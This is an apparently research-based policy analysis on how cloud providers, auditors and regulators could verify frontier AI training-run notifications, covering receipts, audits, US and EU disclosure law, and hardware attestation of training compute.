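Secret keys are necessary because few companies could train a frontier model, and most of their names are public. If the two sides exchanged names hashed without a key, either could hash the names of all the likely companies and see which hashes matched, so the list would offer almost no secrecy.

Masking prevents that attack, but a participant can still cheat by putting guesses on its list. A provider that wanted to know whether a rival had filed a notice could submit the rival's name with 39 invented ones. A count of one would mean the rival had filed. The provider could also run the comparison twice and leave out one customer the second time. If the count fell from 38 to 37, that customer had filed a notice.

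*EsPRESSo* distinguishes between participants that follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from it, and malicious ones that may break its rules. A protocol that is secure against the first kind may not be secure against the second. Even a protocol that stops participants from breaking the rules doesn't verify that the entries on a list are real customers. An auditor would have to check the list first, and the authority would have to limit how often the provider could repeat the comparison.

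The authority could instead give every notification a long random number, which the developer would pass on to its provider. Nobody could guess these numbers, so false entries would be useless. But the provider would depend on the customer to supply the number, as it does with a receipt, and would already know which customers hadn't supplied one.

Ordinary mistakes could also produce a wrong count. *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* (2022) explains that private set intersection finds only exact matches, so a notice from a parent company wouldn't match a cloud contract signed by its subsidiary. If the lists contain only company names, a developer that notified one run would match even if it had hidden another. Each entry would have to identify an individual run, for example by including the provider's name and the month training starts.

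Errors in the cryptography are harder to spot. *Mistakes of A Popular Protocol Calculating Private Set Intersection and Union Cardinality* (2022) found and corrected errors in a published protocol for counting matches. An authority would be wise to use a well-tested implementation.

The result is also of limited use on its own. The authority knows that two customers lack a match but not which two, and one of them may have a valid exemption. Someone has to look at the provider's records to find out.

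### Auditing the provider's records

An independent auditor could examine those records without passing customers' names to a government:

1. For each large customer, the provider keeps the order, the total chip-hours used, and the receipt or exemption statement.
2. The auditor obtains the list of large customers and chooses a random sample.
3. For each customer in the sample, the auditor checks that the receipt is genuine and covers the chips used.
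4. The auditor tells the authority how many files it checked and how many lacked a valid receipt, without naming the customers. What happens to those customers depends on the rules for exception reports.

The provider learns which files the auditor chose, and the auditor sees the customers' names and chip use. The auditor therefore has to be bound by confidentiality and should not work for competing developers.

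Suppose two of the provider's 40 large customers have not notified their runs, and the auditor checks ten. The chance that the sample misses one of them is 30/40, because 30 customers are outside the sample. If it does, the chance that it also misses the other is 29/39. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

1 − (30/40 × 29/39) = 44 percent

With a sample of 20, the calculation is 1 − (20/40 × 19/39), or 76 percent. The same method gives the results for other numbers of unnotified customers:

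| Customers checked, out of 40 | One unnotified | Two unnotified | Four unnotified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 44% | 70% |
| 20 | 50% | 76% | 95% |
| 30 | 75% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of two unnotified customers, the auditor would have to check 31 of the 40. It might as well check them all, since reading 40 receipts costs very little compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Sampling makes more sense for slower work, such as reconstructing a customer's chip use from the original metering data, which the auditor could do for ten customers after checking every receipt.

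Repeating the audit also helps. If the auditor took a new random sample of ten every quarter, and the same two customers remained in the records, it would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them within a year. But a 90-day run could finish months before then. Heim and colleagues suggest that spot checks may be enough for less risky activities, while riskier ones may need continuous monitoring.

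These percentages assume that the list of 40 is complete. A provider that wanted to protect a customer could leave it off the list, and no sample would include it. The auditor therefore has to compare the list with the provider's total capacity. A provider with 200,000 H100s has 432 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If its records of customers, internal use and idle time add up to only 302.4 million, the missing 129.6 million would be enough for the entire example run. Power use and chip purchase records could help the auditor confirm the provider's total capacity.

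The same comparison would cover the provider's own training runs. Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't be able to avoid oversight by classifying its computing as internal. If the receipt were the only check, the provider would be verifying its own compliance, so an outside auditor is particularly useful here.

An audit also requires the provider to keep its records long enough. The export rules require everyone involved in a shipment, including the carrier, to keep the documents for five years and give them to the authorities on request. A cloud scheme could use the same retention period but normally let only the auditor see the records.

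An auditor that the provider chooses and pays may be reluctant to find fault with its client. The receiving authority could instead choose the auditor and charge the cost to providers, but an American company might object to an auditor chosen by a foreign government.

### Choosing between the designs

Receipts backed by an annual audit would be the most practical combination. The receipt is the only design that checks a run before it starts, and it gives no government new information about the customer's rental unless the developer has to name its provider. Its main weakness is that a provider might not ask for the receipt, which the audit would check. Queries would be a useful backup when an authority has evidence against a particular company. Secret list comparison is harder to justify because it requires an auditor to check the lists and another investigation to identify customers without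 a match.

| Design | What the provider learns | What the receiving authority learns | When it can find a missing notice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | That the customer has notified a run covering this order | Nothing beyond the notice, except possibly the provider's name | Before training | Nobody sees whether the provider asks for it |
| Query | Which customer the authority suspects, unless the name is encrypted | Whether that company rented more than a set amount | After suspicion arises | The authority needs a suspect |
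| Secret list comparison | How many of its large customers lack a match, and roughly how many notices exist | The same number lacking a match, and roughly how many large customers the provider has | Whenever the two sides compare lists | False entries can reveal whether a particular company filed |
| Audit | Which files the auditor checked and what it found | How many files the auditor checked and how many lacked a valid receipt | Usually during or after training | The provider may hide a customer from the auditor |

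## When may a provider name a foreign customer to a government?

American law generally bars a cloud provider from volunteering a customer's records to a U.S. government body, but not from giving them to a foreign government or a private organisation. European law limits what foreign governments can obtain from Europe. A provider that finds a large run without a valid receipt is therefore legally safest if it reports the customer to the authority that should have received the notice, under a contract that allows the report. To name the customer to the U.S. government, it usually needs the customer's consent or a legal order.

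In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) proposed that developers report to their national governments, which would share selected information with each other on agreed criteria. American cloud companies would "backstop" the process by validating that notifications had taken place, but wouldn't routinely report on foreign customers to the US government. The proposal is two sentences long and leaves open what a provider should do when it can't validate a notification.

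### What a provider may volunteer

The main American limit is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which protects the customers of online services. It covers "remote computing services", which it defines as computer storage or processing offered to the public over an electronic communications system. Renting out AI chips appears to fit that definition. A data centre built for a single tenant might not, because it isn't offered to the public.

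Section 2702 of the Act bars these providers from knowingly giving a customer's records to a "governmental entity". Exceptions include disclosures made with the customer's consent, in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, or when necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property. A missing receipt would rarely justify disclosure under either of the last two exceptions.

A "governmental entity" is a federal, state or local body in the United States, so the ban doesn't cover the European Commission or a private auditor. Section 2702 expressly lets a provider give records to anyone who isn't a governmental entity, though the contents of a customer's communications have stronger protection. An American provider could therefore send an exception report about a customer with no receipt to the European Commission more easily than to the Department of Commerce. Contracts, trade-secret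 law and foreign privacy law would still apply.

### What a U.S. agency can demand

To get records from an unwilling provider, an agency must use one of the tools in section 2703 of the same Act, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*.

| Tool | What the agency can get | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | The customer's name, address, network addresses and payment details, session times, start date and types of service | A subpoena authorised by statute, or one from a grand jury or trial |
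| Court order under section 2703(d) | Other customer records, which would include chip counts and metering data | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation |
| Warrant | The same records, and the contents of what the customer stores | A warrant under the rules of criminal procedure |
| Consent | Whatever records the customer agreed to disclose | The customer's agreement |

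These tools are poorly suited to cases where a developer has not given notice. Failing to notify the European Commission can lead to a fine in Europe but is not in itself a U.S. crime, so a U.S. agency would have no criminal investigation on which to base a court order. The agency could use a subpoena only if a statute authorised it, and would get only basic details. The U.S. government could obtain more if it was already investigating an offence such as a breach of export controls.

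A regulation can't normally override a statute, so a duty to send exception reports to a U.S. agency would be safest if Congress created it or if it relied on consent. The 2024 Commerce proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which is also the legal basis for American sanctions. Allison and Triolo write that legal scholars criticised earlier uses of that law, partly because they worried that a court challenge could weaken the sanctions too.

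An agency can also ask a provider to preserve records while it seeks an order. The provider must then keep them for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. This would preserve evidence of an unnotified run without revealing anything to the agency in the meantime.

### Getting the customer's consent in advance

A provider could write into its contract that it will report a missing receipt to a named authority. The wording would matter, judging by the cases in Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* on the constitutional limits of monitoring cloud customers. Courts disagree about whether accepting a provider's terms of service amounts to consent to a search:

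- In *Bohannon*, a federal court in California held that a customer had consented to Microsoft's scan of his files by accepting its terms.
- In *Warshak*, an appeals court held that customers could still expect privacy in their emails even though the internet provider's terms let it access them.
- In *DiTomasso*, a New York court distinguished a policy that mentioned law enforcement in passing from one that made clear the provider would actively assist.

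All three cases concern individuals' accounts and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. They still suggest that a contract clause should state who will receive a report, what will trigger it and which facts it will contain. A developer whose lawyers negotiated an order for 60,000 chips would find it harder than an ordinary user to claim it hadn't read the terms.

### The provider's own rights

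A cloud provider can challenge a reporting rule on its own behalf, whatever rights its customers have. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, two hotel owners objected to a city law that required hotels to keep guest details for 90 days and show these records to the police on demand. According to SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, the Supreme Court struck down the inspection duty in June 2015 by five votes to four because hotels had no opportunity for review before they had to comply. The digital-rights group EFF explains that the Court based its decision on the hotel owners' rights.

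The remedy was modest, since an officer whose request is refused can, according to JD Supra, issue an administrative subpoena on the spot, which the hotel can then challenge before a neutral decision-maker. The city attorney told the Los Angeles Times that most of the registry law had survived (*High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections*, 2015). A rule that made cloud providers keep receipts would therefore be much easier to defend than one that let officials read them on demand.

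Courts apply looser rules to inspections in a few "closely regulated" industries. The Supreme Court refused to include hotels because they posed no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Little's *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* interprets that decision as narrowing the exception. A government would have a better argument for including frontier AI training, but it couldn't rely on winning.

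*Airbnb v. City of New York* is closer to cloud reporting because it involved bulk data. New York required home-sharing companies to hand over detailed customer information every month. In January 2019 federal judge Paul Engelmayer temporarily blocked the requirement. According to the Data Protection Report (2019), he found that the law probably violated the companies' Fourth Amendment rights, rather than their users'. The companies' claim under the Stored Communications Act didn't meet the standard for an injunction.

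Engelmayer objected to the volume of data and the lack of review. Courthouse News quotes his view that before electronic storage, making a whole industry copy its records on local customers each month "would have been unthinkable". Fortune (2019) reported that the companies also had no neutral forum to contest a demand before each monthly deadline.

A monthly list of every foreign customer with a large cluster would be open to the same challenge. An exception report is easier to justify because it concerns one customer and follows a specific failure, but the provider should still be able to contest the duty to report before facing a penalty. Neither case settles the question for AI, since one concerned local policing, the other was a preliminary ruling by a trial court, and judges may defer more to a national-security rule.

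A reporting duty also raises a First Amendment question, because it compels the provider to speak. Lu expects courts to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test to routine reports. Under this test, the government can require a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial commercial information, as long as the duty isn't unjustified or too burdensome. An exception report could meet the test if it stated only that a customer had ordered a certain number of chips and shown no receipt. Lu expects that courts would be stricter if the provider also had to judge whether the customer's model could help hackers.

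Lu faults the 2024 proposal for tying reports to a model's capabilities without settling how to determine them, although Commerce had intended to publish technical conditions for this purpose. The test also depends on what public interest the report serves. Lu relies on U.S. national security, which less obviously justifies helping another country enforce its own notification law.

Requiring a provider to break into encrypted work would be much harder to defend. Lu argues that making a provider write decryption software would be compelled speech, because the provider would have to contradict its own promises of privacy. Other scholars reply that purely functional code isn't protected speech. Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI over unlocking an iPhone could have tested this question, but the FBI got into the phone by other means. A receipt check avoids the issue because it requires no decryption.

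### The foreign customer's rights

A foreign developer has weaker constitutional protection than its American provider. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to American agents' search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. How far that ruling extends to a foreign company's data on servers in Texas is less settled.

Even an American customer would struggle to keep its chip-hours private on constitutional grounds. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. In 1979, the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the telephone numbers a caller dials. Lu concludes that the amendment probably does not protect records of how much computing a customer bought and used, but probably does protect encrypted training data and models. She points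 to later decisions on mobile phones, in which the Court gave more weight to how much digital records reveal and how little choice people have about creating them.

The protection for content could still matter if the law made providers look for unnotified runs. The Fourth Amendment doesn't normally apply to a private company's search, but it can if the company acts as the government's agent. Lu cites cases about child-abuse images, in which courts held that online services were not government agents when they scanned files voluntarily, even though the law required them to report what they found. She thinks the 2024 Commerce proposal would also have avoided this problem, since it required providers to report what they knew but not to search. A law that made them scan customers' training data would be riskier. Asking a customer for a receipt doesn't involve searching its data.

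If software flags a customer and no employee checks the result, officials who look at the underlying files may see more than the company did. Federal appeals courts are split on whether officials need a warrant in that case. A provider could reduce the risk by having an employee confirm that a receipt is missing before it reports anyone.

Foreign customers have rights under the Stored Communications Act, which protects "customers" without limiting the term to Americans. Any person harmed by a wilful violation of the Act can sue the United States for damages.

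### European limits on telling Washington

Since September 2025, Article 32 of the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to take technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if the disclosure would conflict with EU or member state law. Trade-secret law could create such a conflict, as could the French "blocking statute", which since 1968 has restricted handing over commercial information for use in foreign proceedings.

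A foreign order is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty under which countries gather evidence for each other. Without an agreement, a provider facing such a conflict can comply only if three conditions hold:

- The foreign legal system requires the order to be reasoned, proportionate and specific, for example by linking it to particular suspects.
- A foreign court can review the provider's objections.
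- That court can take account of interests that EU law protects.

The provider must then hand over as little as the order permits, and must normally tell the customer first. It can delay telling the customer if the order is for law enforcement and secrecy is necessary.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people, such as an employee's email address or the identity of an individual owner. It usually does not cover a company's name and registration number. Under Article 48, a foreign order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, although the regulation allows transfers on other grounds. The 2024 Commerce reports would have included owners' identities and the internet addresses used to manage an account, both of which could be personal data, but an exception report can omit them.

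### When two orders conflict

The clearest conflict comes from the CLOUD Act, a 2018 U.S. law that requires a provider to produce records in its "possession, custody, or control" whether they are inside or outside the United States.

Suppose a French developer rents chips from the Irish subsidiary of an American provider, and the billing records are in Dublin. U.S. prosecutors suspect that the developer is training a model for a restricted Chinese company, and a judge orders the provider to produce the records. The American parent has to comply if it controls them. But if French law forbids the disclosure, Article 32 bars the provider from complying unless a treaty applies or the three conditions are met.

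The provider can ask the American judge to cancel or narrow the order, but the only grounds in section 2703(d) are that the request is unusually voluminous or otherwise imposes an undue burden. The CLOUD Act added a procedure for conflicts with foreign law, which a provider must normally use within 14 days. It covers only the contents of communications, not billing records, and only the laws of governments that have a qualifying agreement with the United States. Congress left in place the common-law doctrine of comity, under which American courts can weigh another country's interests. The provider would probably have to rely on that doctrine to persuade the American judge and to show that the order met Article 32's third condition.

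A provider can avoid this conflict by reporting a European customer only to a European authority, because no foreign government then receives any information. Keeping a European customer's billing records in the United States would avoid Article 32, but would do little to reassure the customer.

### An escalation sequence

The following sequence is an illustration, and no government has adopted it. As in the earlier example, the developer plans to rent 60,000 H100 chips from 1 March in a country that requires notice before training starts. This time the developer has not filed the notice, and its contract requires a receipt by 10 February.

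| Step | Date | What the provider discloses | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing receipt | 10 February | Nothing | Nobody |
| Query | 11 February | That it has no valid receipt for the order | The customer |
| Time to correct | 11–25 February | Nothing more | Nobody |
| Refusal of further capacity | 1 March | That it will withhold the chips until it has a receipt or an exemption statement | The customer |
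| Exception report | 8 March | The customer's legal name and registration number, that the order was large enough for a notifiable run, that there is no valid receipt, and any explanation the customer gave | The receiving authority |
| Legal order | Later | Only the records that the order lists, such as chip counts and rental dates | The body entitled to receive them |

The sequence ends as soon as the customer produces a valid receipt or a plausible exemption statement. Most cases should end at the query, since a customer may have forgotten to send the receipt or may have filed under its parent company's name.

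At the 2023 price of $5 per chip-hour, a provider that refuses capacity and leaves 60,000 chips idle loses $7.2 million a day in rent. It therefore has a reason to accept a weak excuse, but a fixed deadline for the exception report limits how long it can keep doing so.

The provider refuses only new chips and extensions. It leaves the customer's existing chips running so that a clerical error doesn't interrupt legitimate work. Once it has heard from the developer, an authority can order a run stopped.

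If the customer cancels the order after the query without explaining itself, the provider should still report it, because the customer may try another provider. A customer that abandoned its project for innocent reasons can say so, and the provider would include this explanation in the report.

In the EU, a customer may lawfully have no receipt on 1 March, because notice can be due after training starts. The provider would ask the customer for a signed statement of the due date and hand over the chips. The time to correct a missing notice would begin only after the due date.

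### Who should receive the exception report?

The natural recipient of a provider's report is the authority that the developer was required to notify. That authority can check its own files, and it learns only what the developer should already have told it. It isn't always the developer's own government. A Japanese developer that plans to release a model in the EU has to notify the European Commission, so a report to the Japanese government would name the developer to a government that hadn't required notice.

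Reporting to the U.S. government has a practical advantage, because the United States controls the export of the chips and can act against the provider directly. But it would also give the United States intelligence from a check on compliance with another country's law. It would also need consent or new legislation, and could breach European law if the records came from Europe. Even without such reports, the U.S. government can use legal process when it has its own grounds for suspicion.

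A neutral body, such as an independent auditor, could receive reports from all providers and pass on only those that meet agreed criteria. It might, for example, hold a report about a cancelled order until another provider reported the same company. The Stored Communications Act would permit providers to share records with a private body, but that body would have to be independent of the government in practice. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), an appeals court treated a non-profit centre that receives reports of child-abuse images as a governmental entity or agent. A court might reach the same conclusion about a neutral body that forwarded every name to a U.S. agency.

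Choosing which authority receives the information doesn't help if that authority is complicit, for instance because the developer is a state laboratory. Allison and Triolo leave open how governments should treat training runs by companies from countries outside an agreement. A confirmation check isn't suited to either case, so the United States would have to rely on export controls or its own reporting rules.

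### Surveillance or silence

Critics can reasonably fear that exceptions will grow and that the reports could, in effect, become routine disclosure. A threshold set at a fixed number of computing operations covers more customers as chips get faster, even if nobody amends the rule. Officials who receive a name and a date will want the chip count, then the dataset, and other agencies will ask for copies.

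Foreign customers have already objected. Allison and Triolo describe a political and popular backlash in France against the CLOUD Act. They also cite a group of French AI experts who warned President Macron that the American plan for cloud reporting endangered privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo suspect that the warning partly reflected the influence of Mistral, a French AI company, but think other allies probably shared the concern. They think unilateral rules could strengthen Europeans who want security certifications that favour local clouds, and give privacy activists new grounds to challenge data transfers to the United States.

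Customers couldn't all leave Amazon, Microsoft and Google quickly, because in April 2024 the three held about two-thirds of a world cloud market worth roughly $180 billion. But a frontier developer that wants to leave needs only one other supplier with enough chips.

A provider can also do harm by staying silent. If it refuses to supply the chips but reports nothing, it protects a developer that broke the law. If it supplies them anyway, it earns hundreds of millions of dollars from the breach. In both cases, honest competitors have disclosed their plans to a regulator while the developer has not. A confidential filing is a small burden compared with the cost of a frontier run, and a developer that files on time never appears in an exception report.

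The case for reporting is stronger if the report goes to the receiving authority, follows a chance to correct mistakes and contains a fixed set of facts. A developer can hardly claim a right to hide a run that it was legally required to disclose to that authority. The surveillance objection is more persuasive against automatically sending copies to the US government, because the developer may have no duty to disclose the run there. Fear of losing customers is another reason to prefer the narrower report.

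### Safeguards against wider use

A purpose limit would let the authority use a report only to find out whether a developer was required to file a notice and had done so. The limit needs to be in legislation, because a contract between a provider and its customer can't bind a government. A broadly worded purpose would still permit broad use. American banks, for example, search for named suspects under a counter-terrorism law, but most of these searches concern money laundering.

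Deleting the reports would limit what later officials could do with them. If the developer proves that it filed or was exempt, the authority could delete the report within 30 days and keep only an anonymous count. The provider would still have to keep the receipt or exemption statement for its auditor, and a U.S. preservation request could delay it from deleting its other records. A court could therefore still order the provider to hand over the information after the authority had deleted its copy.

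The provider should also send the customer a copy of any exception report. The escalation sequence already warns the customer twice, so keeping the report secret would rarely serve a purpose. However, a U.S. agency that obtains customer records under section 2703 doesn't have to tell the customer, and a court can forbid the provider from telling them. A contract can therefore promise notice only where the law allows it.

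Each year the authority could publish how many reports it received, how many turned out to be mistakes and how many led to legal orders, which would show whether exceptions were growing. It should combine the figures for all providers and leave out customers' countries, because a single report about a country with one frontier developer would identify that developer.

Court review must let the provider contest a reporting duty before it pays a penalty, as *Patel* and *Airbnb* suggest. It must also let the customer show an independent official that no receipt was due. In the illustration, the customer could do so between 1 and 8 March, while the provider is still holding back the chips. If a 90-day run is already under way, each week of review uses up about a thirteenth of it, so the official would have to decide within days.

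Damages are a weaker protection. Under the Stored Communications Act, a customer harmed by a wilful violation can claim its actual losses from the U.S. government, or $10,000 if that is more. The customer would have to prove its losses from the disclosure, and by then a competitor might already know the customer's training schedule.

Lu also recommends limiting which companies a monitoring law covers and what the government can ask for, ideally to objective measurements that providers already hold. She accepts that this makes oversight less useful, because the easiest facts to measure may reveal little about the danger. An exception report limited in this way can alert an authority to a run it didn't know about, but the authority will have to ask the developer what the run is for.

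## Can anyone check that a notification is accurate without seeing the model?

A cloud provider can already check whether a customer used more chip time than its notification covered, without seeing the customer's code, data or weights. Verifying how many operations went into a particular model is much harder, and verifying that the customer trained nothing else is harder still. Both checks need either a protected place to examine the customer's work or hardware that nobody yet makes in quantity.

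### Comparing the meter with the notice

In the running example, the developer's receipt covers up to 129.6 million H100-hours. Before training, the provider compares the receipt with the order, but the customer may later extend the rental or add a second cluster. When the rental ends, the provider can add up the hours it billed and sign a statement that the total was "within" or "above" the amount on the receipt. If the provider gives this statement to the developer, which passes it to the receiving authority, the provider doesn't have to disclose anything to a government itself.

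An answer of "within" from the provider limits the size of the run but doesn't confirm the declared 1.6 × 10^26 operations. That figure is based on the chips running at 34 percent of peak speed. At 50 percent, the same chip-hours would yield 2.3 × 10^26 operations, and the provider would still answer "within". The maximum for those chip-hours with 16-bit numbers is 4.6 × 10^26.

An "above" result doesn't prove under-reporting either, because some of the hours may not count toward the legal total. It is enough reason to question the developer, but not to fine it.

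The authority has to trust the provider's meter, or an auditor who has checked it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates billing records "currently deployable", the top grade on a four-step scale that runs down to "speculative".

### Declared and undeclared runs

Erben and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cheating. A developer can declare a run but understate its compute, or leave the run out altogether.

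Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator check a declared figure by comparing an estimate based on the hardware with one based on the model's design. EU law already lets the European Commission request the information for both, and the regulator could make a third estimate from the energy used in training. Estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, so they would treat only an implausible gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach.

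The developer supplies all these figures and could falsify them consistently. Suppose it trains a model with 1.33 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens for 90 days, which takes about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. If it reports 10 trillion tokens and 45 days, both estimates come to 8 × 10^25, half the true figure. The provider's meter would expose the lie by showing 90 days of use. The two checks work better together, although the provider's data gives only an upper bound.

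Once the model is finished, a regulator could also estimate its training compute from its performance. Language models get better at predicting unseen text fairly predictably as developers add compute, so a model that performs far better than expected for its declared compute may have used more, though better data or a more efficient method could also explain the difference. Erben and colleagues propose this for spot checks on models declared to be clearly below the threshold.

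If a run is undeclared, the regulator has no figure to test. It has to find out who could have trained a large model, for example by identifying big cloud customers, mapping large clusters or requiring chip sellers to disclose major sales. Whistleblowers can help expose both inaccurate notifications and undeclared runs, and they need no new technology. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that their usefulness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

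### Re-running part of the training

An inspector could check a declared run more directly by repeating pieces of it. Jia and colleagues developed the underlying idea, called proof-of-learning, and Shavit adapted it for regulators in 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises Shavit's version, which would work roughly like this:

1. During training, software built into the chips regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and computes its hash. The inspector receives the hash, which doesn't reveal the weights but would expose any later change to the snapshot.
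2. The developer keeps the snapshots, along with a record of the data and code it used between them. Together these form a training transcript.
3. The inspector chooses some segments of the transcript, and the developer loads them onto a neutral cluster that both sides trust.
4. The cluster repeats the training in each segment and checks that it arrives at the next snapshot.

A match shows that the developer carried out those steps as declared. The inspector can then work out the run's total compute from the number of steps and the operations in each.

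The results rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives an algorithm that allows for this. It re-runs a few layers of the model for a few steps inside a protected area of a processor. After checking the hashes of the stored weights, it calculates the layers' output and fails the segment if

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ > τ

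where y is the recorded output, ŷ is the recalculated one and τ is the permitted relative error. It then checks the updates to the weights as well. Repeating only some layers is cheaper than re-running the whole model.

Random checks are good at finding widespread cheating but can miss a single large lie. Suppose a developer divides its transcript into 1,000 segments and hides half the run in one of them by reporting millions of training steps as a few thousand. An inspector who re-runs 50 segments at random has a 5 percent chance of choosing that one. Looking first at segments where the weights changed unusually fast would help, but Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-runs as an unsolved problem.

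The transcript contains everything the developer wants to keep secret, so keeping it private depends on the neutral cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls infrastructure that rival states would both trust "a tall order". Allied countries might find it easier to agree on a site, though a developer would still object to one run by a competing cloud company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the whole method as "requires R&D", because protocols that are both efficient and provably secure don't exist yet.

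A zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would remove the need for the neutral cluster. A developer could use one to prove that it had carried out each training step without showing anyone the data or weights. But producing the proof takes a lot of extra computing, and Shavit rejected the idea as too inefficient for large runs.

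Progress since then has been at a much smaller scale. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes researchers as beginning to formalise and prototype such proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) regards fine-tuning as the natural starting point, specifically fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to a large, fixed model. It also describes a proof that takes less computation, in an amount that doesn't grow with the number of training steps. But that proof certifies how well the model performs on inputs an auditor chooses, not how much compute was used to train it.

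### What existing chips can attest

Some recent chips can produce an attestation, a signed statement about what they are running, as part of confidential computing. The chip sets up a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator can't read or alter through software. It then measures the program loaded there and signs the result with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer.

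This basic attestation covers the software loaded at the start. To verify a training run, the developer also needs a record of the data and code loaded later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, on signed records of this kind. At first, auditors would have to read the records themselves, which would reveal details of the model. Later, a program inside the protected area could check the records and issue a certificate showing only that the run had passed.

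Attestation has been hard to scale to many chips. On Nvidia's H100, the protection doesn't encrypt the chip's own memory or the fast links between chips, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The newer Blackwell generation encrypts the links between chips in the same system, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated attestation as "requires R&D" partly because it couldn't cover several chips at once, and Blackwell removes that reason. But a frontier run connects hundreds or thousands of such systems, and an auditor would need a consistent record from all of them.

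### Why physical access matters

Companies designed confidential computing to protect a customer's data from other tenants and the cloud company's own software, but generally not to withstand someone who opens the server and attaches equipment to it. *PAL*M* (2026), a method for attesting the properties of large models on H100s and Intel processors, explicitly leaves physical attacks out of scope.

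*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, use an interposer, a small device that the attacker inserts between a memory module and its slot. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. In TEE.fail, the attacker observes these repetitions and works out the secrets behind them. Battering RAM makes the processor treat one location in memory as several.

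An attacker who obtains the key that signs attestations can sign false ones. A developer could then run twice the declared number of operations and produce a valid-looking certificate for only half of them. A software update can't fix the underlying weakness, because the encryption is built into the processor.

The risk of tampering therefore depends as much on who controls the data centre as on which chip is inside. A customer that rents from a U.S. provider never touches the machines, so it would need the provider's help to attach an interposer. *TEE Anchor* makes a similar point about guarded cloud sites. But a developer with its own data centre, or a cloud provider training its own model, may have the access and a motive to cheat.

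Petrie and Aarne think that attestation on existing chips may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. They don't expect it to withstand sophisticated opponents with unrestricted physical access to the chips. Training runs on rented chips are closer to the domestic case, provided the receiving authority trusts the American provider to guard its data centers.

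### Counting operations on the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious approach, called flexHEG, which would add hardware designed for verification. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that observes the data and instructions going in and out.

The guarantee processor would count the operations behind each intermediate result and attach a signed record to it. The next chip to use that result would add its own operations and pass the record on. By the end, the records would trace the finished weights back to their random starting values. The system would have to avoid counting the same operations twice when several chips used one result.

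In the running example, each of the 60,000 chips would contribute about 2.7 × 10^21 operations. The processors could add up these counts and certify only that the run used less than 1.7 × 10^26 operations. The authority would learn that the notice was accurate to within a few percent, but neither it nor the provider would learn the exact total. This would be much more precise than the chip-hour check, and it would keep the developer's training efficiency secret.

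The count could still miss some compute if a developer did part of the work on other machines and brought in the result disguised as ordinary training data. This would matter for private synthetic data, because the compute used to generate it counts toward the EU total. Petrie and colleagues think the problem is probably solvable.

Everyone would also have to trust the enclosure, the guarantee processor and the factories that made them. The proposal would use open-source designs that outsiders can examine. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to also need occasional physical inspections.

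The main obstacle is time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. An add-on for existing chips would be quicker. One candidate would replace the network card, which handles the data passing between servers. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to chips already in use.

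A prototype that measures power use exists, but the complete system does not. A provider could use the H100's existing counters sooner, but they were made for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's built-in software may be able to interfere with them.

Experts disagree about whether such hardware could ever satisfy rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

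### Why it is harder to prove that nothing else ran

A developer needs records of a declared run to show that it took place, and records of everything its chips did to show that the developer trained nothing else. Verification researchers call this compute accounting. The operator verifies each job, adds up the chip-hours and shows that too few remain for a hidden run.

The permitted gap can be very small. The provider in the audit example, with 200,000 H100s, has 432 million chip-hours available in 90 days. A hidden run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours at 40 percent of peak speed, so the provider would have to account for at least 84 percent of its capacity to rule one out. For a run at the EU threshold, it would have to account for more than 98 percent over 90 days, or 99.6 percent over a full year.

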